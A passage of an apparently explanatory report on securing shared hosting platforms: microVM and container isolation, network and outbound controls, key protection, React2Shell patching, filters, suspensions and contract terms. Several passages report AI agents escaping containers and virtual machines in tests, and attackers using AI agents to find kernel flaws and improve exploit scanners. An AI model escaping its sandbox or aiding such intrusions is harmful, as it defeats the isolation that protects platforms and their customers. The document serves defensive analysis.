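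A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and processor features isolate it from the host. Firecracker, which AWS built for its Lambda service, is the best-known system of this kind. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside the microVM must still get past Firecracker, the program on the host that runs it. antiTree's *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026) describes a further layer, the jailer, which sets up a restricted environment, drops its own privileges and then starts Firecracker. An attacker who took control of Firecracker would therefore have few rights on the host.

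| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Firecracker microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shares with the host | The whole kernel | The parts of the kernel that the substitute kernel still uses | The host kernel code that handles the microVM's network traffic and other input and output |
| Start-up time | 0.57 seconds (Docker) | 0.68 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Other overheads | Very low | Slow system calls, file access and memory copying | Slower memory copying, some networking overhead |
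| Types of flaw that can allow an escape | Unsafe settings, flaws in the container software, flaws in the host kernel | Flaws in the substitute kernel, or in the host functions it uses | Flaws in Firecracker, in the jailer, or in the host kernel |

The start-up times come from *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which promotes a competing product called Edera, so its comparison may understate the others' performance. If the figures are right, a Firecracker microVM takes about 1.9 seconds longer to start than a Docker container. That delay matters little for a two-minute build but more than doubles the total time for a one-second code snippet. A platform can hide the delay by starting microVMs in advance, but it then pays for unused memory.

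gVisor starts quickly but slows some applications while they run. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) describes high overheads for system calls and slower input and output, so a database would suffer more than a program that mostly does arithmetic. Some software also relies on system calls that gVisor does not fully support, and debugging tools are among the likeliest to fail because they need unusually close access to other processes.

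*A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) questions whether the extra overhead always improves security, because it found that ordinary containers exercised less of the host kernel's code than almost any alternative, including Kata. But the amount of code a system uses is only a rough guide to how easily an attacker can exploit it. An attacker in a container can send requests directly to the host kernel, which an attacker in a microVM can reach only indirectly.

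A flaw called PwnEscape showed in October 2026 that a workload can exploit the host kernel without direct access to it. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Paulos Yibelo, a researcher at the security company pwn.ai, found the flaw during a public challenge to break out of Vercel's sandboxes. Each sandbox is a Firecracker microVM, but the flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, which processes traffic from the microVM. On Vercel's live systems, Yibelo could read the host's memory about 32 bytes at a time. On his own machines, he could also take full control of the host or crash it along with every sandbox on it.

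Vercel said that nobody in the challenge had read a customer's files or secrets, and The Hacker News found no reports of real attacks using the flaw. In November, iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reported another demonstration of an escape. Fixing a shared kernel is disruptive because a host usually has to restart to load the new version. *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* (Guyot, 2026) reported that hosting companies had begun restarting servers by October 19.

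AI now helps people find such flaws. Yibelo told The Hacker News that GPT-5.6 Sol was the "primary reasoning engine" in his research, though people directed it and checked its results. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found in tests that AI agents reliably escaped containers with common configuration mistakes and sometimes exploited harder flaws. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that agents escaped traditional virtual machines and that Firecracker partly contained them.

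A platform that runs strangers' code has good reason to use microVMs or gVisor, but it should also keep valuable credentials off the host. The partial escape at Railway was so damaging because the host held the build servers' credential. Running each build in a separate virtual machine protects other customers' builds, but it doesn't protect a powerful credential stored inside that machine.

None of these technologies automatically stops a workload from using computing power that its neighbours need. To prevent this, a platform must cap each workload's share of the processor. Many platforms let workloads exceed their usual share when the machine has spare capacity, which is cheaper for everyone and helps websites handle sudden rushes. A strict cap would have contained the cryptocurrency miners that Dunnagan and Chen describe at Railway, but it would also slow honest customers when they are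 busiest.

### Separating customers' networks

An attacker who can reach a valuable system over the network may not need to escape the container. At Zeabur in August, the attacker went from a customer's container to the routing cache over an internal network that Zeabur had left open between projects.

The usual defence is to block all internal connections except the necessary ones. Each customer gets a private network on which its applications can reach one another, but not other customers' applications or the control plane. Customers who split an application across several projects have to request connections that used to work automatically. If they forget, the application often waits for a reply until it times out, which can look like a bug in its code.

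The barrier usually fails where exceptions are made to it. Every workload needs a few shared services, such as internet address lookup, and the platform's own maintenance jobs need to cross the barrier. Each exception should lead to only one service, and that service should hold nothing it doesn't need. Zeabur has since separated routing information from user credentials, so an attacker who reached the routing cache again should find only addresses. Railway has restricted which services its build servers can reach. This restriction would have made their stolen credential less useful even if other systems still wrongly accepted it.

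### Closing outbound access

The platform or the customer has to limit a workload's internet connections to prevent attacks on outsiders, such as the one launched from Modal against Hugging Face.

When outbound access is closed, a firewall blocks every connection except those to destinations on the customer's list. The firewall should run outside the workload, because an attacker with full control of a container or microVM can change any rules inside it. Compare the Cloud's *Vercel Stakes $1 Million on Nobody Breaking Its AI Sandbox* (2026) describes this arrangement at Vercel, where the firewall runs on the host and also intercepts address lookups, which an attacker could otherwise use to smuggle data out.

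Attackers can still target an allowed destination or use it as a relay. If the CyberGym application on Modal needed to fetch benchmark files from Hugging Face, its owner would have put that site on the list, and the firewall would have let through at least some of the attack. But the agents could not have used the container to try leaked credentials on unlisted services, and they probably could not have used it to join Hugging Face's internal network. If the application only had to compile code and return a result, it may not have needed outbound access.

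Large general-purpose sites cause a similar problem. Many applications need to download software from a code-hosting site, where an attacker can also open an account and leave stolen data. A firewall that inspects the content of each request could allow downloads and block uploads, but it would have to decrypt the traffic, which adds cost, breaks some software and creates another system that can read customers' secrets.

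Closing outbound access by default would break many legitimate applications. A customer whose program checks whether websites are online can't list every address in advance, and even a simple application may depend on services its owner doesn't know about. These problems help explain why Modal and E2B leave outbound access open. A platform could reasonably close it by default only for workloads that accept code from strangers, since these are easier to abuse and often need few connections. For other applications, the platform could record the destinations used over several days and offer them to the customer as an allowlist. That list would omit anything the application contacts only once a month, and would include the attacker's addresses if the break-in had already happened.

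Modal also recommends accepting incoming connections only from an allowlist of approved internet addresses. This would have suited the CyberGym application if only a few researchers used it, but a public website can't restrict connections this way.

### The metadata service

Most large clouds run a metadata service at an internal address, where a rented machine can get information about itself. This information often includes temporary credentials, which let software on the machine use other cloud services without a stored key. On a shared host, those credentials usually belong to the platform, so a customer's workload that can reach the address may get the platform's permissions.

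An attacker may not have to run code. If an application fetches web pages for its visitors, an attacker can give it the internal address to fetch instead. In 2019, a human intruder used a flaw of this type to get AWS credentials from a system belonging to Capital One, an American bank, and copied data on about 100 million people in the United States.

Later that year, AWS introduced a version of the service that requires the caller to obtain a session token first. This usually stops an attacker who can only trick an application into fetching a page, but not one who can run code in the workload. A platform therefore also has to block customers' workloads from reaching the service's address and give the host as few permissions as possible.

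Blocking the metadata service's address breaks software that expects temporary credentials from it. The software's owner may respond by pasting a permanent key into an environment variable, which is worse. A platform can avoid this by running its own identity service, which gives each workload credentials for that workload alone.

### Why a compromised application exposes its keys

An application that calls an AI service has to send its key with each request, so it needs a readable copy of the key while it runs. An attacker who runs code with the application's permissions can read that copy too. It makes little difference whether the key was encrypted in a database, came from a dedicated secrets manager or arrived in an environment variable. Removing the key from the environment variables after start-up doesn't solve the problem either, because the application still needs a readable copy.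 eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* describes attackers who got LiteLLM's master key from the running program.

A platform can prevent an attacker from stealing a key by never giving it to the application. The application sends its requests without the key, and a program outside the workload adds it on the way out. Vercel offers this for its sandboxes, according to *Vercel launches public bounty to test sandbox escape* (Lagonsin, 2026). An attacker inside the sandbox can still send requests through that program and run up a bill, but can't take or sell the key, and loses access when the platform shuts down the workload. The method works best for services that accept a key in a web request, and many databases use other ways to log in. A developer who can't see the key may also find it harder to work out why a service is rejecting it.

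### Scope, expiry and short-lived tokens

Narrow scope limits what a thief can do with the keys an application does need. For example, a key might allow one application to read one database, but not to delete it or manage the account. Zeabur's old keys had no such limits. Its newer access tokens have scopes and expiry dates, and customers can see the time, origin and action of each request made with a token.

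Limiting a credential's scope works only if the system that receives the credential checks the scope. Cooper and colleagues describe a scheduling program that accepted Railway's build credential even though that credential had a narrow purpose. Keeping scope narrow also takes work. When a new feature fails because a key lacks a permission, a developer in a hurry may grant the key every permission and never remove the extra ones.

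Expiry limits how long a stolen key works. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) found that groups were using stolen credentials months after other groups had taken them, and a 30-day expiry would have prevented much of that. It would not have protected the Bedrock key described earlier, because heavy misuse of that key began four days after the first test. A credential that lasted an hour would have passed the first test but expired before the heavy misuse began.

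Replacing keys by hand every hour is impractical, so very short lifetimes require identity tokens. The platform gives the workload a token, which is a signed statement that identifies it, such as "project A, live version". The workload presents the token to an outside service, which checks the signature and the identity and returns a credential that lasts perhaps an hour. Neither the customer nor the platform has to store a permanent key. An attacker who controls the workload can keep requesting new credentials, but loses access soon after the customer regains control.

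This system's security depends on the rules for accepting a statement. If a service accepts any workload on the platform instead of one named project, any customer can pose as any other. Railway's attacker got temporary cloud credentials through a mistake in Railway's trust rules, and the credentials' short lifetimes did not prevent that step. Applications also need the identity service to stay online, and not every outside service accepts such tokens.

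Where permanent keys remain, customers need a quick way to replace them. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) estimates that one project on Vercel commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects might have 500 to 1,500 credentials. At ten minutes each, replacing 1,500 credentials would take 250 hours. Since October 30, Railway has automatically redeployed connected applications when a customer regenerates a database password or a storage credential, according to Railway's *Changelog #0314* (2026). This covers only credentials that applications receive by reference through Railway's variables. Customers still have to update any keys they typed in directly, usually including the AI provider keys that the October attacker wanted most.

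### Storage that the platform cannot decrypt in bulk

A platform rarely has to decrypt every customer's variables at once, and it can design its storage around that.

A platform can limit what a thief could take by storing fewer secrets centrally. Zeabur moved some customers' variables to their dedicated servers and stopped keeping the login passwords and private keys of newly purchased servers. Copying the central database would then not expose these secrets, though a thief who could log in to a dedicated server might still get the variables stored there. Moving the variables also makes the customer more dependent on a single machine and its backups.

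A platform that stores variables centrally can limit how fast anyone decrypts them. Railway's attacker sent requests to the key-management service for 152 minutes and may have decrypted variables in up to 100,000 workspaces, or about 660 a minute. If the service had let each internal system decrypt variables for only ten workspaces a minute, the attacker could have reached about 1,500 workspaces through one system. Ten is an invented figure, and a real limit would have to vary with each system's normal work. At ten a minute, a single system would take almost a week to restart 100,000 workspaces after an outage, so the limit would also need an emergency override, which an attacker would try to use too.

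A third approach is to make stored values hard to read back. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which hides its value after they save it and restricts internal access. This setting was off by default when Vercel was breached in April 2026. The intruder, who got in through a compromised outside application, could read some customers' unmarked variables but apparently not the marked ones. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected that AI had sped up the attack, mainly because the intruder moved so quickly, but no one has documented that an AI agent was involved.

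Marking every new variable as sensitive would be a better default. The main inconvenience is that customers could no longer check a saved value for typos and would have to enter it again.

### Spending limits at AI providers

A spending limit works even when nobody has noticed a theft. If each of the roughly 720,000 successful calls made with the stolen Bedrock key over 30 hours had cost two cents, the total would have been about $14,400. A $200 limit would have stopped the calls after roughly 25 minutes.

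The company that issues the key must enforce the spending limit, as the OpenCode Console thefts showed. The limit also has to block further requests once it is reached. Some budget tools only send an email, and some billing figures arrive hours late, by which time a fast thief may have spent far more than the budget.

A low limit can take the customer's own application offline if a thief uses up the allowance or the product suddenly becomes popular. Separate keys and limits for each application, if the provider offers them, reduce this problem and make it easier to prove which charges came from a thief. Limits cover only charges, so they would not protect a database password or a cryptocurrency wallet.

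AI providers can also help by searching for leaked keys. Trend Micro reports that one Vercel customer said OpenAI had warned him about a leaked key nine days before Vercel disclosed its breach. He said he had stored that key only on Vercel.

### Which barriers to build first

Different barriers would have changed different incidents, though an attacker stopped by one of them might have found another route.

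| Barrier | Spillover it mainly limits | Incident it would have changed | AI agent in that incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate virtual machine for each workload | Entry into the platform and other workloads | Railway, October 2026: the escape from one build would not have exposed other builds on the same machine | Strongly suspected |
| Processor caps | Slowdowns for neighbours | Railway, December 2025: miners could not have taken as much computing power | Not mentioned |
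| Separate customer networks | Entry into the platform | Zeabur, August 2026: the attacker could not have reached the routing cache from NextChat | Not mentioned |
| Closed outbound access | Attacks on outsiders | Modal, July 2026: the container would have been much less useful against Hugging Face | Documented |
| Metadata protection | Entry into the platform or the customer's cloud account | Capital One, 2019: the intruder would have had more trouble getting credentials | None |
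| Narrow scope | Entry into the platform, misuse of stolen keys | Zeabur, August 2026: the administrator's key would not have led to control of the AWS account | Not mentioned |
| Expiry and short-lived tokens | Misuse of stolen keys | Zeabur, October 2026: administrator tokens from January 2024 would no longer have worked | Suspected |
| Limits on bulk decryption | Theft of stored keys | Railway, October 2026: the attacker would have decrypted fewer customers' variables | Strongly suspected |
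| Spending limits | Charges on stolen keys | The stolen Bedrock key, autumn 2026: the calls would have stopped much sooner | Suspected |

A small platform can't build all of these at once, so it should start by separating networks, removing unnecessary credentials from shared systems and limiting what the remaining ones can access. These measures take engineers' time but hardly slow customers' applications, and they would have interrupted the August attack on Zeabur at several points. Moving every workload into its own virtual machine takes more resources, and is most urgent for builds and sandboxes, which routinely run unvetted code.

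Closed outbound access is the hardest limit to persuade customers and platforms to adopt. Customers have to deal with the broken connections and platforms have to answer the complaints, while most of the benefit goes to outsiders who pay neither.

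## Patching, blocking and suspending customers' code

Better isolation, keys with fewer permissions and spending limits reduce the damage after a break-in. A hosting platform can also try to prevent break-ins, but that means interfering with customers' code, and a mistake may take a working application offline. In December 2025, a flaw in a very common web technology forced most large platforms to decide how much they would interfere.

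### React2Shell

React is an open-source toolkit for building web pages, and React Server Components is the part that prepares pages on the server. The researcher Lachlan Davidson found a flaw in it, CVE-2025-55182, better known as React2Shell. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* classifies it as unsafe deserialization. The server turned data from a visitor back into working objects without checking it properly, so the visitor could slip in instructions. An attacker could run code on the server with one request and no login. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

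Next.js uses React Server Components, and applications built with Next.js versions 15.0.0 to 16.0.6 were vulnerable. Vercel both maintains Next.js and hosts applications built with it.

Davidson reported the flaw on November 29 to Meta, which created React, and the React team published it with a fix on December 3. In between, Vercel warned AWS, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and others so they could prepare. CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel's sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* reports that Vercel's chief technology officer, Talha Tariq, relied on personal contacts at those companies and thinks the industry needs a more lasting arrangement. Smaller platforms are the most likely to miss a warning passed through personal contacts. Railway heard about the flaw from a third party on December 3, the day it became public.

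AWS and Cloudflare saw attempts to exploit the React2Shell flaw within hours. Many early attackers were using published exploits that did not work. One made 116 attempts over about an hour, apparently correcting the exploit against a live target (The Record, *Chinese hackers exploiting React2Shell bug impacting countless websites, Amazon researchers say*). A working exploit was public after about 30 hours, according to Davidson's site, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). The security company Darktrace later put a decoy server online and recorded activity within two minutes (Jones, *React2Shell Reflections*, 2026).

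Cloudflare's filters for the flaw had matched 582 million requests by December 11, but that count is a poor measure of break-ins. Several of the most common tools behind those requests belong to security teams, and Microsoft found that most of the successful exploits it detected came from authorized tests. Unit 42 had confirmed attacks on more than 60 organizations by mid-December.

### AI in the React2Shell attacks

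The best evidence of AI use comes from a server that an attacker left exposed to the internet. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes more than 13,000 files on the server, including logs of a scanner that had searched millions of targets and confirmed more than 900 break-ins through React2Shell. The attacker used two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenClaw. Claude Code read the scanner's code, investigated why the scanner had missed targets and planned improvements.

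AI agents are documented in this campaign, but mainly doing engineering work for the attacker. An automated scanner broke into the targets, which is cheaper than running an agent against each one. The stolen files included tens of thousands of settings files, and keys for AI services were the largest category of credentials in them.

Darktrace found another set of attack tools that an AI model had probably written, according to SC Media's *AI-generated React2Shell malware infects 90-plus hosts*. Darktrace pointed to unusually wordy comments in the code, a line claiming an educational purpose, and a detection program that rated the text at least 76% AI-generated. This evidence is not conclusive, and a person can run an AI-written script without an agent. The attacker had infected about 91 machines and earned roughly $5 in cryptocurrency.

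The Record's account of the first attacks, which Amazon linked to Chinese state groups, does not mention AI agents. Cisco Talos counted at least 766 compromised machines in a further campaign, which it describes as automated, but automation does not imply that an AI agent was involved. The attack takes a single request, so attackers hardly need an agent to carry it out.

### The patching race

If a platform leaves everything to its customers, their safety depends on how fast they patch. Suppose 100,000 applications are vulnerable when a flaw becomes public, and customers patch half of the remainder every seven days. After *t* days, the number still exposed is

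*N*(*t*) = 100,000 × (1/2)^(*t*/7)

After ten hours (0.417 days), 96% of the applications are still exposed. The table compares this with the share still exposed when customers patch half of the remaining applications every two days.

| Time since publication | What attackers had done by then in a real case | Still exposed, halving every 7 days | Still exposed, halving every 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
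| 10 hours | Exploited the flaw in the Marimo notebook | 96,000 | 87,000 |
| 30 hours | Obtained a working public exploit for React2Shell | 88,000 | 65,000 |
| 2 days | Installed cryptocurrency miners through React2Shell | 82,000 | 50,000 |
| 13 days | Hijacked applications on Railway | 28,000 | 1,100 |

Faster patching makes little difference in the first ten hours but a large difference by the second week. Google Cloud recommends blocking attacks with a filter within 24 hours and installing the full patch within 72 hours. In the slower example, about 74,000 applications would still lack the full patch after 72 hours.

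The formula probably underestimates how long unmaintained applications stay vulnerable. It predicts that fewer than one of the 100,000 would still be vulnerable by April 10, 2026, yet the Bissa attacker was still archiving victims' files that month. Some of those break-ins may have been months old, but more likely, patching slows down once the attentive customers have finished.

Patching also does not remove an intruder who is already inside. In *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell*, Kino and Yano (2026) advise checking for a compromise as well as installing the fix, because visible damage to a website may hide something worse. Vercel urged customers to replace their secrets if their application was online and unpatched on the afternoon of December 4, Pacific time.

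### Railway's outage of December 16

React2Shell was also the flaw behind the cryptocurrency mining that slowed fewer than 10% of workloads on Railway. The company already had request filters and kept refining them, but at 07:05 UTC on December 16 its engineers got an alert that performance was falling across the platform. By 07:40 they had traced the problem to many workloads using far too much processor time, and at 08:30 they found the mining program inside customers' applications.

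The attackers had sent requests in a form that Railway had not seen before. The miners left the shared machines short of processing power. This shortage also disrupted less than 1% of traffic on the private network that connects customers' applications, and Amsterdam was affected most.

Railway blocked the mining program, started removing infected workloads and refused new builds that contained a vulnerable version of Next.js. It had known about the flaw for 13 days by then. Refusing those builds from the start would have caught customers who updated their applications during those 13 days, but not applications that nobody had touched, so it might not have prevented the outage.

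The flaw was outside Railway's control, as Dunnagan and Chen say, but Railway decided how much processing power one customer's application could take from another's. Dunnagan and Chen do not mention an AI agent.

### Warnings, logins and scans

A warning is the mildest step a platform can take, since the customer still makes every decision. Vercel put a banner in its dashboard for customers with vulnerable applications. Railway warned customers through its forum, social media, email and notices inside its product. But the customers who read warnings are mostly the ones who would have patched anyway, and the email address on file for an abandoned application may no longer be in use.

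Requiring a login by default would protect many applications that were never meant for the public. The platform has to check the login before the request reaches the application, because a login page inside the application would not reliably stop an attack like React2Shell, which needed no authentication.

Vercel offers a check of this kind for test versions and old versions of an application, which can stay online after the customer has patched the main one. Five days after the flaw became public, Vercel's *React2Shell Security Bulletin* (2025) strongly recommended turning the check on but did not require it. Customers can also create shareable links and exceptions that bypass the check. It can't protect pages that must be open to the public, such as a shop's main page.

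A platform can also look for vulnerable applications by scanning their public addresses. During React2Shell, scanners were good at recognizing unpatched versions of Next.js, but Davidson warned that the hosting platform had already protected some of the flagged applications in another way. A faulty test can also miss a vulnerable application. The surest test is to run a real exploit, but Vercel advised customers not to try this on their live systems. It is usually better for a platform to check the list of installed components, which it can read because it builds the application.

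### Request filters

A request filter, or web application firewall, checks incoming requests and blocks those that look like attacks. It protects applications whether or not their owners still maintain them, and it can be ready before a flaw is public, as Vercel's was for React2Shell. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* reports more than 6 million blocked attempts against vulnerable applications in the following weeks.

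The filter can only check what a request looks like, because running the code to see what it does would carry out any attack it contained. Attackers can therefore disguise the same attack in different ways. Vercel offered $50,000 for each new way past its filter. The 116 researchers who took part found 20 distinct techniques, for which Vercel paid $1 million, and it released 20 updates in the first 48 hours. Vercel shared the techniques with other platforms, but attackers still got past Railway's filters on December 16.

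When a customer forgets to patch, one application stays exposed, but an attack disguised to get past a filter works against every unpatched application behind it. Suppose that in the seven-day example a filter blocks everything for 13 days and then fails. It has prevented about 72% of the total exposure, counted in application-days, but the 28,000 applications still unpatched all become reachable at once. That number would be higher if customers had patched more slowly because they trusted the filter.

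Changing a filter in a hurry is risky too. On December 5, Cloudflare (2025) was raising the amount of each request that its filter could read from 128 KB to 1 MB, to protect more React users. This change was going out gradually, but an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so engineers turned the tool off through a system that updates the whole network within seconds. This triggered an old bug, which for 25 minutes affected customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

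Railway had similar trouble on a smaller scale in February 2026. Saraceno and Walton report that an emergency filter rollout caused errors on about 2,700 endpoints, and that the next day the filter briefly blocked some legitimate visitors from Asia.

React2Shell was also unusually well suited to filtering, because nearly every version of the attack had recognizable parts. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 12 later flaws, published in May. Existing rules covered one of them. Cloudflare could not block attacks on four others without the risk of breaking applications, and for five it could offer only rules tailored to a particular customer. It was still investigating the other two. Vercel added no filter rules for the May flaws, because it judged that filters could not block the attacks reliably.

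### Refusing builds and changing the code

Vercel, like Railway, refused new deployments of vulnerable versions. This stops the problem from growing and alerts customers who are actively working on an application, but it doesn't affect anything already running. It can also stop a customer from releasing an urgent, unrelated repair, such as a fix for a broken checkout page, until they upgrade. Upgrading was not always simple, since users of some experimental Next.js versions had to go back to an earlier one.

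Vercel's AI agent could find vulnerable projects and propose the upgrade, which the customer had to accept. Vercel went further with applications made with v0, its AI tool for building them, and began patching those automatically over several days, though it told users not to wait. The difference is reasonable because someone who asked an AI tool for an application may not know what Next.js is, and Vercel's tool had chosen the vulnerable version.

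An automatic patch may break an application that depended on the old behaviour. A large company would notice in its tests, but a small customer may have no tests and learn about it from a complaint. The platform can reduce the risk by keeping the previous version ready, although restoring it also restores the flaw.

As a middle course between filtering requests and rewriting code, a platform can change the environment in which the application runs so that the attack no longer works. Deno, another hosting company, did this first. Vercel adapted the idea by blocking the way of running code that React2Shell depended on, after testing the change and finding no legitimate application that it would harm. The protection now covers 96% of Vercel's traffic and raises an alert whenever an attack gets past the filter.

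Those alerts are better evidence that the filter worked than the 6 million blocked requests, because a count of blocked requests doesn't include the attacks that got through. But the alerts can't reveal attacks on the remaining 4% of traffic, or attacks made before Vercel installed the protection. The method also works only when exploiting the flaw requires something that legitimate applications never use.

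A platform can mostly avoid interfering with customers' code when it runs the vulnerable layer itself. Vercel's *Security Bulletins* (2026) shows that Vercel installed a Linux kernel update on its own machines, but in the same few days customers had to upgrade Better Auth, a login component with 12 newly published flaws, themselves. In August, Vercel (2026) announced that applications it hosted were safe from two critical Next.js flaws without any action by customers.

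Next.js (2026) schedules its routine security releases and supplies firewall rules with them, starting with a release planned for July 21. Customers can set aside time to upgrade and platforms can prepare, but attackers also know the date and can study the fix as soon as it appears.

### Suspension and the cost of a mistake

Suspending a workload stops an attack even when nobody knows how the attacker got in. It also takes an innocent customer's service offline, which is roughly the harm an attacker might have caused.

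On the morning of February 11, 2026, Railway's engineers found a new pattern of abuse and wrote a rule to detect and stop it, according to the company's *Incident Report* (Over, 2026). They turned the rule on at 14:33 UTC. It was too broad, and Railway began shutting down legitimate workloads, including customers' databases. Engineers noticed at 14:47 and withdrew the rule nine minutes later, but restarting everything took until 18:31.

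About 3% of workloads went down. Applications elsewhere also failed if they relied on a stopped database. For a while the dashboard showed stopped workloads as active, which could easily have misled customers looking for the cause. Atuin, a developer tool that had moved to Railway about two months earlier, was offline for about two hours, its longest outage in around five years (Atuin, 2026).

The attack in December slowed up to 10% of workloads, whereas this attempt to prevent abuse stopped 3% completely. For many customers, the stoppage was worse than the slowdown. Railway knew by 09:22 that the abuse was not affecting customers, so it could have waited another day.

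Railway had tested the rule on a separate system and then done a dry run on the live one, flagging workloads without stopping them. Over reports that the dry run identified abuse accurately and the errors appeared only when Railway turned enforcement on. The dry run should have listed the workloads that the rule would stop, so either nobody checked enough of that list or the live rule behaved differently. Over does not say which.

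Even a much more accurate rule can stop mostly innocent customers. Suppose a platform runs a million workloads, of which 200 are hijacked, and a rule matches all 200 but also 0.1% of the rest. The platform would suspend about 1,000 legitimate workloads along with the 200 hijacked ones, so five of every six suspensions would be mistakes. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever abuse is rare. A known mining program is much safer grounds for suspension than a general pattern of behaviour, because few honest customers run it.

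Railway has promised longer tests, more gradual rollouts and safeguards for known legitimate types of program. Those safeguards would have protected the databases, though an attacker may try to disguise a miner as a database. Where the only harm is heavy processor use, a platform can slow the workload instead of stopping it. It could also cut a suspicious workload's outbound access while a person reviews it.

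Three months later, on May 19, Google Cloud suspended Railway's own production account, which took down Railway's dashboard and stopped its machines on Google Cloud. Khanduri and De Arkland write that Railway regained access to the account within about 20 minutes of the first alert, but its machines were still off and its disks unreachable. InfoQ (2026) reports that Railway blamed an incorrect automated action affecting many accounts, that Google gave no public explanation, and that one Railway customer made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud. When one platform rents from another, a mistaken suspension can affect all of the renting platform's customers, including those who have never dealt with the company that made the mistake.

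### Consent and privacy

Providers handled consent differently. Alibaba Cloud let customers turn on scans of their machines, and its new filter rules protected those who had chosen automatic updates. Cloudflare turned on its React2Shell rules for all customers, including free ones. Fastly did the same for a related React flaw and told customers how to opt out (*Added virtual patch for CVE-2025-55184*, 2025). AWS added a rule to one of its standard filter sets and offered another for customers to install themselves, advising them to test it for disruption. According to AWS's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025), even customers of fully managed services had to update their own copies of React.

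It seems right for a platform to apply an emergency filter by default and let customers opt out. Customers who want the filter may not see a request for permission in time, and those who don't want it can turn it off. The case for asking first is stronger with automatic patches, which can change how an application behaves long after the emergency. A platform could ask at sign-up by offering automatic security updates that the customer can decline.

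These measures also require the platform to inspect things customers may consider private. A list of installed components reveals little, but a filter that scans whole requests processes whatever visitors type, including passwords and medical questions, and those visitors have no agreement with the platform. The platform usually handles that traffic already, so the added risk depends mainly on what it records and how long it keeps those records.

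Railway went further during the December outage and traced programs inside customers' running applications to find out what the miner was doing. Tracing was easy to justify while the platform was failing, but it would be much harder to justify as a routine practice because it could expose a customer's data or trade secrets.

### Agents that check customers' code

Most of these defences rely on somebody having found the flaw, whereas an AI agent can look for new flaws in a customer's own code. At about $4 a check, a platform could check 100,000 applications for $400,000, less than half of what Vercel paid for ways around one filter. Unlike many customers, the platform also has its own reason to prevent harm to neighbours.

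The agent would have to read the customer's private source code, not just a list of components, which is a good reason to require consent. Keeping its findings would also be dangerous, because a central list of unfixed flaws in 100,000 applications would be more useful to an attacker than most of the applications, and platforms such as Zeabur have a poor record of protecting central stores. A platform could send each report to the customer and delete its own copy, but it would then have trouble following up. The platform would also have to consider whether knowing about a flaw gives it a legal duty to act.

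Agents are probably most useful for improving the milder measures, such as warnings. Customers can easily ignore a warning that a component is out of date. An agent can write thousands of warnings that each include a tested fix for the customer's own code, which the customer can accept in a minute. Vercel has already found AI models useful for turning researchers' reports into tests for its filter.

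The case for suspending applications changes much less. A flaw in an application is not evidence that anyone has exploited it, and an agent may be wrong about the flaw. A platform that suspended every application an agent considered vulnerable would repeat Railway's mistake of February 11, probably on a larger scale.

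## What hosting contracts say about losses

After a break-in, a customer usually claims money first from its hosting platform, under a contract it accepted by ticking a box. The customer can rarely recover much under that contract, and may owe money if an outsider sues the platform.

AWS (2026) last updated its customer agreement on June 1, and Modal's *Software as a Service Agreement* (2026) took effect in May. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) dates from January 29 and covers larger customers. Smaller customers accept Railway's *Terms of Service*, which also cap damages and rule out class actions. Vercel's *Terms of Service* has no date, but ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, found Vercel's indemnity clause in a copy from September 10 (*Provision record*, 2026). ConductAtlas, which uses a language model to write its summaries, dates Google Cloud's terms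 to October 12.

These terms can change between sign-up and a break-in. AWS and Vercel can change theirs immediately by posting a new version. Google (2026) generally allows 30 days before a material change to its cloud terms applies. Railway's enterprise customers keep their old terms until they renew or place a new order, and Modal needs a signed document to amend an existing agreement.

### Who has to secure the code and the keys

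The platforms promise security in general terms. AWS, for example, promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers protect their content. Its customers must configure the services properly, protect their accounts and keep backups.

Vercel makes customers "solely responsible" for their code and accepts no liability for unauthorized access to the extent that an insecure customer project caused it "in whole or in part". If Zeabur had used that wording, it could have argued that it owed nothing to the customer with the outdated NextChat, even though Zeabur's own mistakes caused most of the damage. The argument would not have worked against its other customers, whose applications played no part in the attack.

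Vercel maintains Next.js but also excludes it from the agreement, because it supplies the software under an open-source licence. A customer attacked through React2Shell therefore could not bring a claim over the flaw under the hosting contract.

Modal forbids customers to "allow any third party direct access to or use of the Service". The customer whose endpoint let anyone on the internet run code in July may have broken that rule. But Modal sells sandboxes for running unvetted code, so the customer could reply that strangers were using its application, not Modal's service directly.

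If a platform breaks its security promises, the customer may still get no money. If Modal fails to maintain its safeguards, the customer's only remedy is "prompt correction" of the problem. A Railway enterprise customer can terminate the agreement if Railway neither fixes a security failure nor offers an acceptable plan within 30 days.

### Caps, indemnities and suspension

A liability cap limits the total that one party can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. In hosting contracts, these are mostly the platform's losses when a third party sues it.

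| Terms | Cap on the platform's liability | Customer's indemnity | Right to suspend | Usage run up by an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, June 1, 2026 | 12 months' payments for the service involved | Claims about any activity under the account; no cap | At once, on notice, if there is a risk to AWS or others | Customer pays, unless AWS's breach caused it |
| Google Cloud, October 12, 2026 | 12 months' fees, or $5,000 for free services | Claims about the customer's data, applications or breaches of the use policy | If the customer does not fix a violation within 24 hours | Customer answers for its account |
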